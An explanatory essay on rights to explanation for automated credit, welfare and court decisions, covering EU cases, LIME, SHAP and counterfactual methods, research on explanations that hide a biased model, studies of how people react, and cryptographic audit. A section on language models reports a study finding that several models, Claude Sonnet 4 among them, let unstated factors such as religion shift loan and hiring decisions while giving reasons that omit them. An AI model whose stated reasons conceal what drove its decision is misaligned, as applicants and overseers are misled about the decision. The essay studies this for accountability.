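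In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after a customer complained. The bank's software had rejected the customer's credit card application despite a high income and a good credit score. When the customer asked why, the bank gave only general information about its scoring. Górski regards the authority as the first to require a justification for an automated decision.

Górski also complains more broadly that organisations can comply with these laws on paper without telling people anything useful. Banks often choose simple models that their own experts can understand, but they use this understanding mainly to improve the models. The EU's data protection authorities recommend explaining which kinds of data an organisation uses, why they are relevant, how it builds a profile and how the profile affects the decision. The invented lender could cover all of this in a standard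 letter to every applicant, truthfully explaining that missed payments predict default without mentioning that the applicant's file contained a missed payment.

Since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, such a letter is probably unlawful in cases that Article 22 covers. But someone still has to complain about it, and a person who receives a polite, apparently complete letter may see no reason to.

*An Uninterpretable Right* objects more fundamentally that rights to explanation are reassuring but misleading, because machines do not reason the way legal explanations assume. This is a serious problem when a complex model has learned patterns that nobody can put into words, but much less so for a scorecard or when the mistake is a wrong entry in someone's file.

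Even a successful claim may leave the original decision in place. OQ and CK won rulings about explanations, but the rulings did not award OQ a loan or CK a phone contract. The published cases don't show how many people have used an explanation to get a decision reversed.

### Using an explanation as a lever

A right to an explanation can be worth having even when the explanation does not lead to a reversal. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the right is essential for accountability, enforcement and redress. Companies know far more about how they score consumers than consumers do, and a duty to explain reduces that advantage.

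A person can ask for an explanation without first proving that the decision was wrong, and she usually does not need a lawyer. If the company refuses, a regulator can punish it for refusing. The Berlin authority could fine the bank without showing that the customer deserved a credit card. Uber's drivers also began by asking for information, and their requests helped lead to the fine against the company.

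A right to an explanation may also benefit people who never ask for one. A lender that has to state its reasons must find out what they are, and may discover that it has been relying on something irrelevant or unlawful. This benefit is plausible but would be hard to measure, because a lender that quietly corrects its model leaves no case to study.

In Stewart's collection of cases, people who had evidence succeeded about equally often with or without a detailed explanation. This suggests that a right to an explanation works best together with a right to see the records. American credit law and the GDPR both give people access to their own data, but neither routinely gives them data about other people. The Houston teachers needed such data to check their ratings, and job applicants usually need it to show discrimination. A court or regulator can ask for it, so an individual's request may be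 most useful when it prompts an official investigation.

All of these rights also depend on the organisation having a true explanation to give. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares what several areas of European law require with what explanation software can do. It finds that different laws call for different kinds of explanation and that existing methods do not fully meet the requirements, especially the requirement that an explanation be correct.

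## Can explanation methods show that a decision was wrong?

LIME, SHAP and similar software give estimated explanations of a complex model's decisions. These explanations may describe the model badly, and even an accurate one may not show a refused applicant whether the decision was wrong.

### How LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). To explain why a model refused a loan applicant, LIME takes four steps:

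1. It makes up thousands of applicants by randomly changing her details.
2. It runs each of them through the lender's model and records the results.
3. It gives more weight to the made-up applicants who resemble her most. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from her details and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. It fits a linear formula with only a few inputs to the weighted results.

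The numbers in that formula are the explanation. They might show that, for people like her, each extra thousand of income raises the estimated chance of repayment by one percentage point. LIME needs to run the model but doesn't need to see inside it. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy, and found that the program relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". But if a model's results change sharply even among very similar applicants, no linear formula will describe them well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits and telling the user.

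Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and divides up the difference between the applicant's result and the average result. It starts from the average, adds the applicant's details one at a time, and measures how much each one changes the estimate. Because these changes can depend on the order in which details are added, SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

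Suppose a model gives a typical applicant a 0.80 chance of repaying. A missed payment alone lowers this to 0.70, a new job alone lowers it to 0.75, and the two together lower it to 0.40.

| Order | Effect of missed payment | Effect of new job |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| New job first | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| Average | −0.225 | −0.175 |

The averages add up to −0.40, the whole difference between 0.80 and 0.40. For d inputs, the share of input i is

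φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every group S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the model's average result when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other way of adding up shares meets three conditions: the shares account for the whole result, a missing input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

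A SHAP value does not measure how the model's output would change if someone corrected an input. Suppose the lender requires a chance of 0.65, and the missed payment on the applicant's record belongs to someone else with the same name. Running the model again without the missed payment raises her chance from 0.40 to 0.75, so she gets the loan. If she only subtracted the missed payment's SHAP value of −0.225 from the original 0.40, she would get 0.625 and might wrongly conclude that she would have been refused anyway.

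With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations of known and unknown inputs, so a common version called Kernel SHAP tries only a sample. It fills in the unknown inputs with other people's values, usually as if the inputs were independent. It may therefore run the model on impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old who has spent 30 years in the same job.

A counterfactual search looks for a similar applicant who would get a different result. In the method that *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* describes, a computer adjusts the applicant's details x to find new details x′ that minimise

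λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is the model's result for the new details, y′ is the result she wants, and d is the distance between the old and new details. The software raises λ until the result is close enough to y′. To measure the distance, it divides the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (how far people typically are from the median) and adds up the scaled changes.

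This scaling can determine which change the applicant hears about. On the scorecard, she could have got the loan with an income of 66 instead of 40, or with no missed payment. If the deviation for income is 10, the income change has a distance of 2.6. But if most applicants have no missed payments, the deviation for missed payments is 0, and the developer has to replace it with another number because the software cannot divide by zero. If the developer uses 0.5, removing the missed payment has a distance of 2, which is less than 2.6, so the applicant hears about the missed payment. If the developer uses 0.25, that distance is 4 and she hears about her income.

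*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* tests the method on a neural network that predicts law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The counterfactuals that gave Black students an average predicted grade always changed their race to white, which exposed the model's bias. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to change the result.

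### How faithful are the explanations?

Different methods often give different explanations of the same decision. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 percent of the data scientists said they came across such disagreements in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. This could reduce confusion, but the methods can still agree on a wrong explanation.

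Two explanation methods can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model ignores differences in income above 30. For an applicant with an income of 60, LIME would correctly show that small changes in income make no difference. SHAP could correctly attribute part of her score to her income, because she scores higher than an average that includes people who earn less than 30.

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires knowing how much each input actually mattered to the model. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a test on a transparent model, where this is known. The test scored each method by how closely its ranking of the inputs matched the true one, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Kernel SHAP scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500, while LIME stayed at about 0.63 regardless of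 the number of samples. The paper says LIME misidentified roughly half of the ten most important inputs, although LIME's overlap score of 0.45 implies that it got about six of the ten right. These rankings describe the model's behaviour across many patients, so they don't show how often an explanation of one patient's result would be wrong.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested whether a trivial change in the data affects explanations. He trained a model to predict from American census data whether people earned more than $50,000. He then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age bracket, using six different sets of brackets, and compared the explanations for 120 people. The prediction changed for at most 5.8 percent of them. But for between 45 and 94 percent, depending on the brackets, the prediction stayed the same while the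 SHAP value for age changed much more than it normally would from rerunning SHAP.

That doesn't make the SHAP values wrong, since the model received a different age. The inputs' order of importance also hardly changed. Patel's results for LIME are more worrying, because LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when he reran it on the same data. A person who got two LIME explanations of the same refusal might see differences that had nothing to do with her case.

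A lender also cannot assume that an accurate model will have good explanations. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and a third method on 32 datasets. It found that more accurate models did not always have better explanations, and that the quality of the explanations seemed to depend mainly on the data.

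Even a perfectly calculated explanation may reveal very little. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation of an applicant's result informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other people more than the result alone does. They prove that SHAP values are not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any size. Every pattern of decisions about other people that was possible before the applicant saw the explanation is still possible afterwards. Counterfactuals have the same problem with smooth models of unlimited complexity.

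Both methods become informative when the model is simple enough, such as when the tree has only a few levels. An applicant who suspects that a lender treats similar people differently would therefore learn more from an explanation if the lender also truthfully told her how complex its model could be.

### Explanations that hide the real reason

A dishonest lender can exploit these weaknesses. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how to hide a biased model behind harmless-looking explanations. The trick relies on the unrealistic applicants that both methods generate. A lender could build a model that discriminates by race against realistic applicants but applies an unbiased rule to unrealistic ones, such as the 20-year-old with 30 years in one job. LIME and SHAP would then mostly describe the unbiased rule.

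Patel reports that Hwang and colleagues found a simpler way to mislead people with SHAP. Preparing the data in certain ways, such as grouping ages into brackets, can make a discriminatory model look neutral. These demonstrations by researchers don't show how often companies do this.

A lender can mislead people even with true explanations. For example, if a rejected applicant would have got the loan with a higher income, and would also have got it if she were white, the lender can tell her only about her income. Huang and Grote (2026) call this risk "explanation hacking" in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*.

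Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, argue that explanations from software serve few of the purposes that reasons serve in law. A judge who has to write down her reasons may think more carefully and change her mind, but an explanation that software adds afterwards cannot improve the decision. They argue that it can still be very effective at making the decision-maker seem more legitimate. This is a good objection to automatic explanations that nobody at the lender reads, but it is weaker when staff use the explanations to check decisions before sending them out.

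### Heat maps in medicine

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), whose criticism of medical explanations Kahn reported, object that knowing how a model reached a diagnosis does not show that a doctor should accept it. One of their targets is the saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) summarises the case against such explanations before replying to it. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that explanation methods could produce reassuring results even for untrained models.

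Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without copying a model's reasoning. They cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used AI to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. With the heat maps, they were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

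This benefit shows that Ghassemi and her co-authors' criticism does not apply equally to every task. A radiologist can look at the marked spot and judge whether there is a lesion, but a loan officer who sees that a model gave weight to an applicant's income can't tell from that income whether the applicant will repay. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge other studies in which explanations made people's decisions worse.

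### An error somewhere nearby

An explanation that looks absurd can give an applicant a much weaker case against a decision than it seems to, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They trained a large decision tree on German credit data. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a loan of 1,382. The applicant seems to have a strong case because asking for more money should not make anyone a safer borrower.

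Their proof separates what the lender decided from what it should have decided. Let p(x) be the true chance that someone with details x will repay, and let τ be the threshold above which the lender approves loans. The right decision for those details, d(x), is to approve if p(x) is above τ and refuse otherwise. The lender's actual decision may differ from d(x) because the lender has only its model's estimate of p(x) and may have recorded the applicant's details wrongly. Freiesleben and colleagues define four kinds of error, ranked from the strongest ground for a challenge to the weakest.

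| Name | Meaning for a refused applicant |
|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | She would in fact have repaid |
| Epistemically contestable | Her true details warranted approval |
| Somewhere contestable | The model makes a wrong decision for some details within a small distance ε of hers |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is wrong for some details within ε of hers |

Only the first two are reasons to overturn her refusal. A counterfactual can at best establish the third, even if she is right that two people with such similar details should get the same decision. The model decided her case and the counterfactual case differently, so if both should have had the same decision, it got at least one of them wrong. If the counterfactual is less than ε away, there is an error within ε of her details, but it may be in the counterfactual case rather than hers.

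Freiesleben and colleagues give an example in which the refusal is correct. Each person has a single detail x between 0 and 1, which is also their true chance of repaying, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. The model wrongly estimates the chance as 2x for people below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for everyone else. It refuses a woman at 0.2, whose estimate is 0.4, and approves a man at 0.26, whose estimate is 0.52. (The paper uses 0.25, which gives an estimate exactly on the threshold.) These two people are very similar and should get the same decision, but the correct decision is to refuse both, so the mistake was approving the man.

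LIME's explanations prove even less. In the same example, the model's estimate for someone at 0.6 falls as x rises, although the true chance goes up. LIME would reveal this, and the person would be right to find it strange. But the model correctly approves everyone near 0.6, so the errors in its estimates there don't lead to any wrong decisions.

When a counterfactual looks strange, the chance that the model got the applicant wrong, rather than the counterfactual person, may be less than even. The search looks for the nearest person with a different result, so it tends to find small pockets of odd decisions. Most people near such a pocket are outside it, and the model's decisions about them may be correct. The German credit tree probably had many pockets, because the researchers let it grow without limit. It classified about 68 percent of test cases correctly, slightly fewer than if it had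 approved everyone. Similar people can also deserve different decisions, since any threshold separates some people who are almost the same.

### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision by the decision-maker's own standards: wrong data, overlooked evidence and disagreement among equally good models.

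Wrong data is the simplest case. If the applicant proves that the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, and the model approves her without it, the lender can defend the refusal only by disputing its own model's result. To make such challenges possible, Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see their data and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. This is more specific than the access to evidence that Stewart found in successful cases, because it includes a way to test whether an error affected the decision.

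Overlooked evidence consists of facts that were not in the model's input. Suppose software flags a student for cheating because of how her essay is written. She can show her professor earlier drafts, handwritten notes and the file's version history. The software may have been right about what the text alone suggested, but the professor should drop the accusation after seeing the new evidence.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the estimates are as good as the evidence allows. Strictly, this holds when the decision threshold is a probability of one half. A lender that requires a 90 percent chance of repayment might use extra evidence to refuse more people who would have repaid, but it would not expect a worse outcome overall, given how it weighs those refusals against loans that are not repaid. In practice, the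 lender has no formula for evidence it did not expect, so the applicant has to persuade someone that it matters.

### When equally good models disagree

The third kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which occurs when models with equal overall accuracy disagree about the same person. A lender can train many models with the same data and procedure, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random numbers used to start training. The models may make the same number of mistakes, but about different people.

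Suppose the lender trains 100 such models. For one applicant, 30 approve and 70 refuse, and the lender happens to use one that refuses. If she should be approved, 70 of the models are wrong, and if she should be refused, 30 are wrong. Either way, a model drawn at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

The 0.3 describes how often the lender would make a mistake about her if it repeatedly drew a model at random, with some draws approving her. It doesn't follow that her actual refusal, which came from one model, has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong. The 70 models that refuse her, including the one the lender used, are all right if she should be refused and all wrong if she should be approved. To estimate how likely each possibility is, the lender would need evidence other than the votes, such as how often similar applicants repaid.

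Agreement among the models does not prove that a decision is correct either. If all 100 refuse her, the minimum error rate is 0, but every model may have used the same false record. Freiesleben and colleagues rule this out by assuming her data are correct.

Multiplicity therefore seems a better reason to review a refusal than to reverse it automatically. The applicant can fairly complain that luck decided her case, since an equally good model would have approved her loan. The lender could remove some of the luck by using the majority decision of all 100 models, but that decision might still be wrong. Training so many models also costs money, and each would have to meet the lender's standards for fairness.

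### What counterfactuals can still do

Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they ask only for evidence strong enough to trigger a review, rather than to overturn the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues' proof does not rule out that counterfactuals can provide such evidence. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan but would have been approved for a larger one has a good reason to ask for a review, even though the refusal may turn out to be right.

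The case for counterfactuals is strongest when a decision is discriminatory. If a job applicant learns that she would have got an interview if she were white, she has grounds to challenge the rejection whether or not she was the best candidate. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical grounds aside. Huang and Grote would let her rely on this counterfactual even if a smaller change, such as one more year of experience, would also have got her the interview.

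But she may have to ask several questions to find it. A model might still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With five characteristics that an employer must not consider, there are 31 combinations to check, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value.

A counterfactual can also help someone show that a generally accurate model does not fit his case. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns that he would have had a low rating if he ate meat. The rating probably reflects the fact that vegans often get too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so he has good reason to think the model is wrong about him. This works only if he knows enough medicine to make the connection.

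Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find wrong data, because the one a person receives may not be the one that reveals the mistake. They think it would be easier for a bank to show applicants its records.

Huang and Grote propose letting people choose a limited number of questions to put to the model, with help from case workers who know the system. This resembles Freiesleben and colleagues' proposal to let people test alternative inputs, and it makes explanation hacking harder because the lender no longer chooses which counterfactuals people see. The number of questions has to be limited because someone who asked enough of them might be able to copy the model or work out private information about others.

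### The reasons language models give

Many language models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and a lender could send this text to an applicant as the model's own explanation. It would read much more like a loan officer's explanation than a list of SHAP values does. But the model also produces this text, so it may leave out what influenced the decision.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They had another language model suggest factors that might matter and write two versions of each application that differed in only one factor. They then counted how often the decision changed in each direction. They called a factor an unverbalized bias if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the tested model gave it as a reason in no more than 30 percent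 of the cases where the decision changed.

In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion instead of a majority one. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where the decision changed. For one pair of otherwise identical applications, it called the debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one explanation and said other strengths outweighed it in the other. An applicant who read either explanation would have found nothing wrong with it.

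In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured women, with no mention of this in their output. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.8 percentage points more often for applicants who seemed proficient in English. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any such shift, including ones that might be legitimate.

A test of the method used a model secretly instructed to be biased and to hide it. The method detected 85 percent of these hidden biases and never mistook a bias that the model openly stated for a hidden one. But changing one factor can accidentally change others, and for a third of the reported biases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the size of the effect included zero. The seven models all date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

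These results fit with earlier experiments that Arcuschin and colleagues describe. In 2025, Karvonen and Marks found race and gender effects of 6 to 12 percentage points in language models' hiring decisions. That same year, Mayne and colleagues found that language models could not reliably state the smallest change that would alter their own decisions. The changes the models gave were either much larger than necessary or too small to work.

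An explanation can also mention a factor and still be unfaithful. Grok 4.1 Fast's answers mentioned one race-related factor 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1's. In loan decisions, Grok's answers often described such factors as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues' method counts this as a mention, so it would not report a hidden bias even if the factor had affected the decision.

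A loan applicant who suspects that her religion counted against her could ask the lender to run her application again with a different religion listed. A single changed answer would prove little, because language models can give different answers to the same question. If a model approves an application half the time by chance, two runs on the same text will disagree half the time. The lender would have to run both versions many times and compare the approval rates.

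## How do people respond to the explanations they are given?

Most people who are refused a loan will read the lender's letter and decide whether to accept or contest the refusal, without asking the lender to test its model. An explanation can influence that choice even if it gives them no way to check the decision.

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, gives the average answers on seven-point scales.

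| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

Even with an explanation, people leaned slightly towards appealing, relative to the midpoint of 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. They were only imagining a case, and someone facing a real sentence or a lawyer's bill might act differently.

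The researchers think explanations build trust mainly by making people feel that the court respects them. They estimate that feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust. The role of respect is less certain than the effect of the explanations themselves, because the researchers decided who got an explanation but not who felt respected. People who trusted the court for some other reason may also have felt more respected by it.

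### Does the style of explanation matter?

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four styles of explanation for decisions such as refused loans and frozen bank accounts. In one invented case, an insurer's software denies a driver called Sarah its cheapest rate. The insurer could tell her any of the following:

- how strongly each factor, such as her age or mileage, counted for or against her
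- that she would have qualified if she had done no more than 10 percent of her driving at night
- that a similar customer, Claire, had an accident the following year
- what percentage of women, of people in their thirties and of other groups she belongs to had qualified

In interviews with 19 people, some objected to any decision based on statistics about others. One participant thought it unfair to expect someone to do badly because a similar person had, but found a loan refusal acceptable when the explanation told the applicant what would have changed the result.

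Binns and colleagues then ran two online experiments. In one, 325 people judged 12 cases each, seeing either the same style of explanation throughout or none. With a few exceptions, the style made no significant difference to how just they thought the decisions were. In the other, 65 people saw all four styles used to explain the same person's refusal. They thought the process was less fair when the explanation described a similar customer than when it described what would have changed the result.

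Someone who gets a single refusal letter is more like the people who saw only one style of explanation, so the style may matter less to her than the facts of her case. The published tests compare the four styles with one another, so they do not show whether any of them was better than no explanation.

The experiments also suggest that understanding a decision is different from accepting it. Participants' ratings of whether the process was fair correlated at 0.69 with their ratings of whether the person deserved the result, where 1 would be a perfect match. Their ratings of how well they understood the process correlated with deservingness at only 0.36. These last ratings reflect how well participants felt they understood, because nobody tested their understanding.

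### Reasons with nothing in them

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, studied official letters using a design similar to a placebo-controlled drug trial. Their 4,250 participants were representative of Germans aged 18 to 69 in age, gender and education. Each read about a refugee who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place and a student who applied for a master's course.

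Some of the letters to the mother contained only the refusal. Others added a placebo, a statement that the city allocates places under the applicable regulations. A third version gave general criteria, such as the capacity of the daycare centres. The two most detailed versions gave these criteria and information about her own case. One added that the centres she had chosen had no free places, and the other that she could have got an offer if she had considered centres further away.

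For each type of letter, half the participants learned that an official had made the decision and half that it was fully automated. They rated the fairness of both the outcome and the applicant's treatment on seven-point scales, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised this average across all three stories, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

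| Reason in the letter | Official decided | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Criteria and the cause in this case | +0.82 | +1.22 |
| Criteria and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |

When an official decided, the placebo raised perceived fairness almost half as much as the actual cause did, but only a quarter as much when the decision was automated. So people respond somewhat to the appearance of a reason, but much more to information about the case, especially when the decision is automated. In the student's case, though, the placebo from an official did as well as the detailed reasons and better than the general criteria.

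Participants generally considered officials fairer than automated systems, by about half a point or more when they were given no reason, a placebo or general criteria, but by only about 0.2 points when they were given a detailed reason. In two experiments, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (*Having Your Day in Robot Court*) also found that people saw a smaller fairness gap between human and AI judges when the AI gave them a hearing and an interpretable decision.

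None of these ratings depended on whether the reason was true, because the participants could not phone the daycare centres to ask about free places.

### When fewer appeals are good news

An appeal takes time and often money, so an explanation that discourages a hopeless one helps the person affected. But if the decision was wrong, discouraging an appeal leaves the mistake in place.

Suppose a welfare office refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Without an explanation, 30 percent appeal, whether or not the refusal was correct. A letter that only reassures people lowers the appeal rate to 20 percent in both groups. A letter that tells people which facts the office relied on lowers the rate to 10 percent among those correctly refused and raises it to 60 percent among those wrongly refused.

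| Letter | Appeals against correct refusals | Appeals against wrong refusals | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Reassuring | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Informative | 90 | 60 | 150 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals. If every justified appeal succeeds, the reassuring letter leaves 80 people with a wrong refusal, ten more than with no explanation, while the informative letter leaves 40. In practice fewer appeals would succeed because, as Freiesleben and colleagues argue, explanations alone do not give sufficient grounds to overturn a decision.

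The Dublin results are consistent with either kind of letter, because the published figures show that people were less inclined to appeal but do not compare correct rulings with mistaken ones. Henning and Langenbach measured perceived fairness, not appeals. These experiments are still relevant to the moral argument that institutions owe people reasons, since they suggest that people value explanations and may take them as a sign of respect. But they cannot show whether explanations help anyone find a mistake.

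An experiment could test whether explanations help people notice mistakes. Every participant would read a financial history and then receive a refusal. For half of them, the refusal would be based on a missed payment that is not in the history. A useful explanation would make people more likely to appeal when the record is false and less likely to appeal when it is correct. A letter that truthfully mentioned only the applicant's low income might make people less likely to appeal in both cases.

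Courts may not be collecting the information needed to settle this in practice. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reports on a Cambridge academic's review of AI in the justice system, which found that the system measures AI's performance only by operational efficiency and not by whether it helps people with their legal problems. A welfare office that judged its letters this way would rate both explanations in the example well, since both save it work.

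### Do explanations help officials catch errors?

An official may have a chance to overrule the AI before a refusal letter goes out. Experiments on people who use AI advice can show whether explanations help them decide when to overrule it, because the researchers usually know the right answer to each task.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between set options. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no help, in comparisons covering 4,589 participants. But that improvement could be due to the advice rather than the explanations. In studies with 7,706 participants, people who had advice with explanations did only slightly better than people who had advice alone.

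Studies with a higher risk of bias from weak methods or reporting tended to find larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations that show similar examples.

A small average gain can also hide a loss for people whose cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose an official checks 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Without explanations, she follows 80 of the right ones and overrules 5 of the wrong ones, so she makes 85 correct decisions. Explanations make her more willing to follow the AI, so she now follows 85 of the right ones but overrules only 1 of the wrong ones, for a total of 86 correct decisions.

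*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports how often people gave up their own first answer for the AI's, separately for right and wrong advice. Participants with no experience of AI switched to wrong advice most often when they read written explanations, 73.3 percent of the time. Experienced participants who read written explanations switched 51.1 percent of the time when the AI was right and 36.9 percent when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Experienced participants who saw bar charts switched to wrong advice 59 percent of the time.

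Researchers can measure how much an explanation changes people's minds by revealing the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses this design, so a change of mind at the last stage reflects the explanation rather than the answer. It concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support. It also recommends measuring whether people recover from the AI's errors, since people can feel confident when they are wrong.

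Trust may make people less likely to check. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants used AI advice to check facts and could look at the evidence behind it. Those who trusted the AI more were more likely to agree with it (a correlation of 0.43), and those who relied on the evidence tended to trust it less. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations do not prove that raising people's trust makes them check less. But if it does, an explanation that reassures an official could deprive the person affected of their best chance of having a mistake corrected.

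People who trust AI may also miss discrimination that works through a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected characteristic. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants worked with a biased model. Those who generally trusted AI noticed direct bias as readily as anyone else, but when the bias worked through a proxy, they were less likely to consider the model unfair and made more unfair decisions themselves. For example, an official would probably be alarmed by an explanation that listed an applicant's gender, but might see nothing wrong with one that listed years of part-time work, even if most people with such a record were women.

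In two experiments on loan approval and the screening of job candidates, the computer scientists Cau and Spano compared explanations of single decisions with explanations of the whole model. They measured accuracy and how much people over-relied on the AI. In both tasks, the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of these outcomes. This may partly reflect how hard the cases were, since a model tends to be more confident about easy ones. But a model can also be confident because of a false record, and then neither its confidence nor a faithful explanation would show the official that the record was wrong.

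Explanations seem to work best when the official can check them against other evidence, as the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study could compare the heat maps with the X-rays. A caseworker who learns that undeclared income raised a claimant's risk score can check this only if she also has the payslips.

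## Can an opaque system be held to account, and would a transparent one do better?

A court or an auditor can hold a welfare office to account for a risk score without understanding how the model produced it. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires the office to justify its conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. That person will want to know whether the office applied the same rule to everyone, whether the rule was lawful and whether it worked. An outsider can check much of this without examining the model's inner workings.

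### Proving that an agency followed its own rule

Kroll, Huey and colleagues argue in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing a program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Even experts often struggle to predict what a program will do by reading its code. A machine-learning system's code may contain only the training method, not the rule it produced. Even when an agency publishes its rule, people can doubt that it used that rule on them. Oran could have studied Rotterdam's whole model without finding out that officials had picked him by other means.

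Kroll and colleagues want agencies to prove what they call procedural regularity, which consists of four guarantees:

- The agency used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone who has the rule and a person's data can reproduce the decision.
- Nobody with an interest in the result controlled any random choices.

The last guarantee matters for systems such as the US diversity visa lottery, which gives out a limited number of visas by chance. If a lottery picks 5 percent of applicants, a corrupt official could rerun it until a friend won, which would take about 20 runs on average, and the final list would show no sign of the reruns.

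Cryptography allows an agency to give these guarantees while keeping its rule secret. In outline, it works like this:

1. Before it knows who will apply, the agency chooses a rule and a long secret number k. It publishes the code c = H(rule, k), where H is a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string. In practice, nobody can work out the rule from c, and the agency cannot find a different rule that gives the same c.
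2. The agency publishes a similar code for each applicant's data.
3. With each decision, it publishes a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces anyone who checks it that the rule behind c, applied to the data behind the applicant's code, gives this result, but it reveals neither the rule nor the data.
4. In a dispute, a court can order the agency to hand over the rule and k, and check that they produce c.

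Whoever controls an ordinary computer log can rewrite it, so it is weaker evidence than an audit log whose integrity the public can verify. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a talk summary from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, describes such audit logs.

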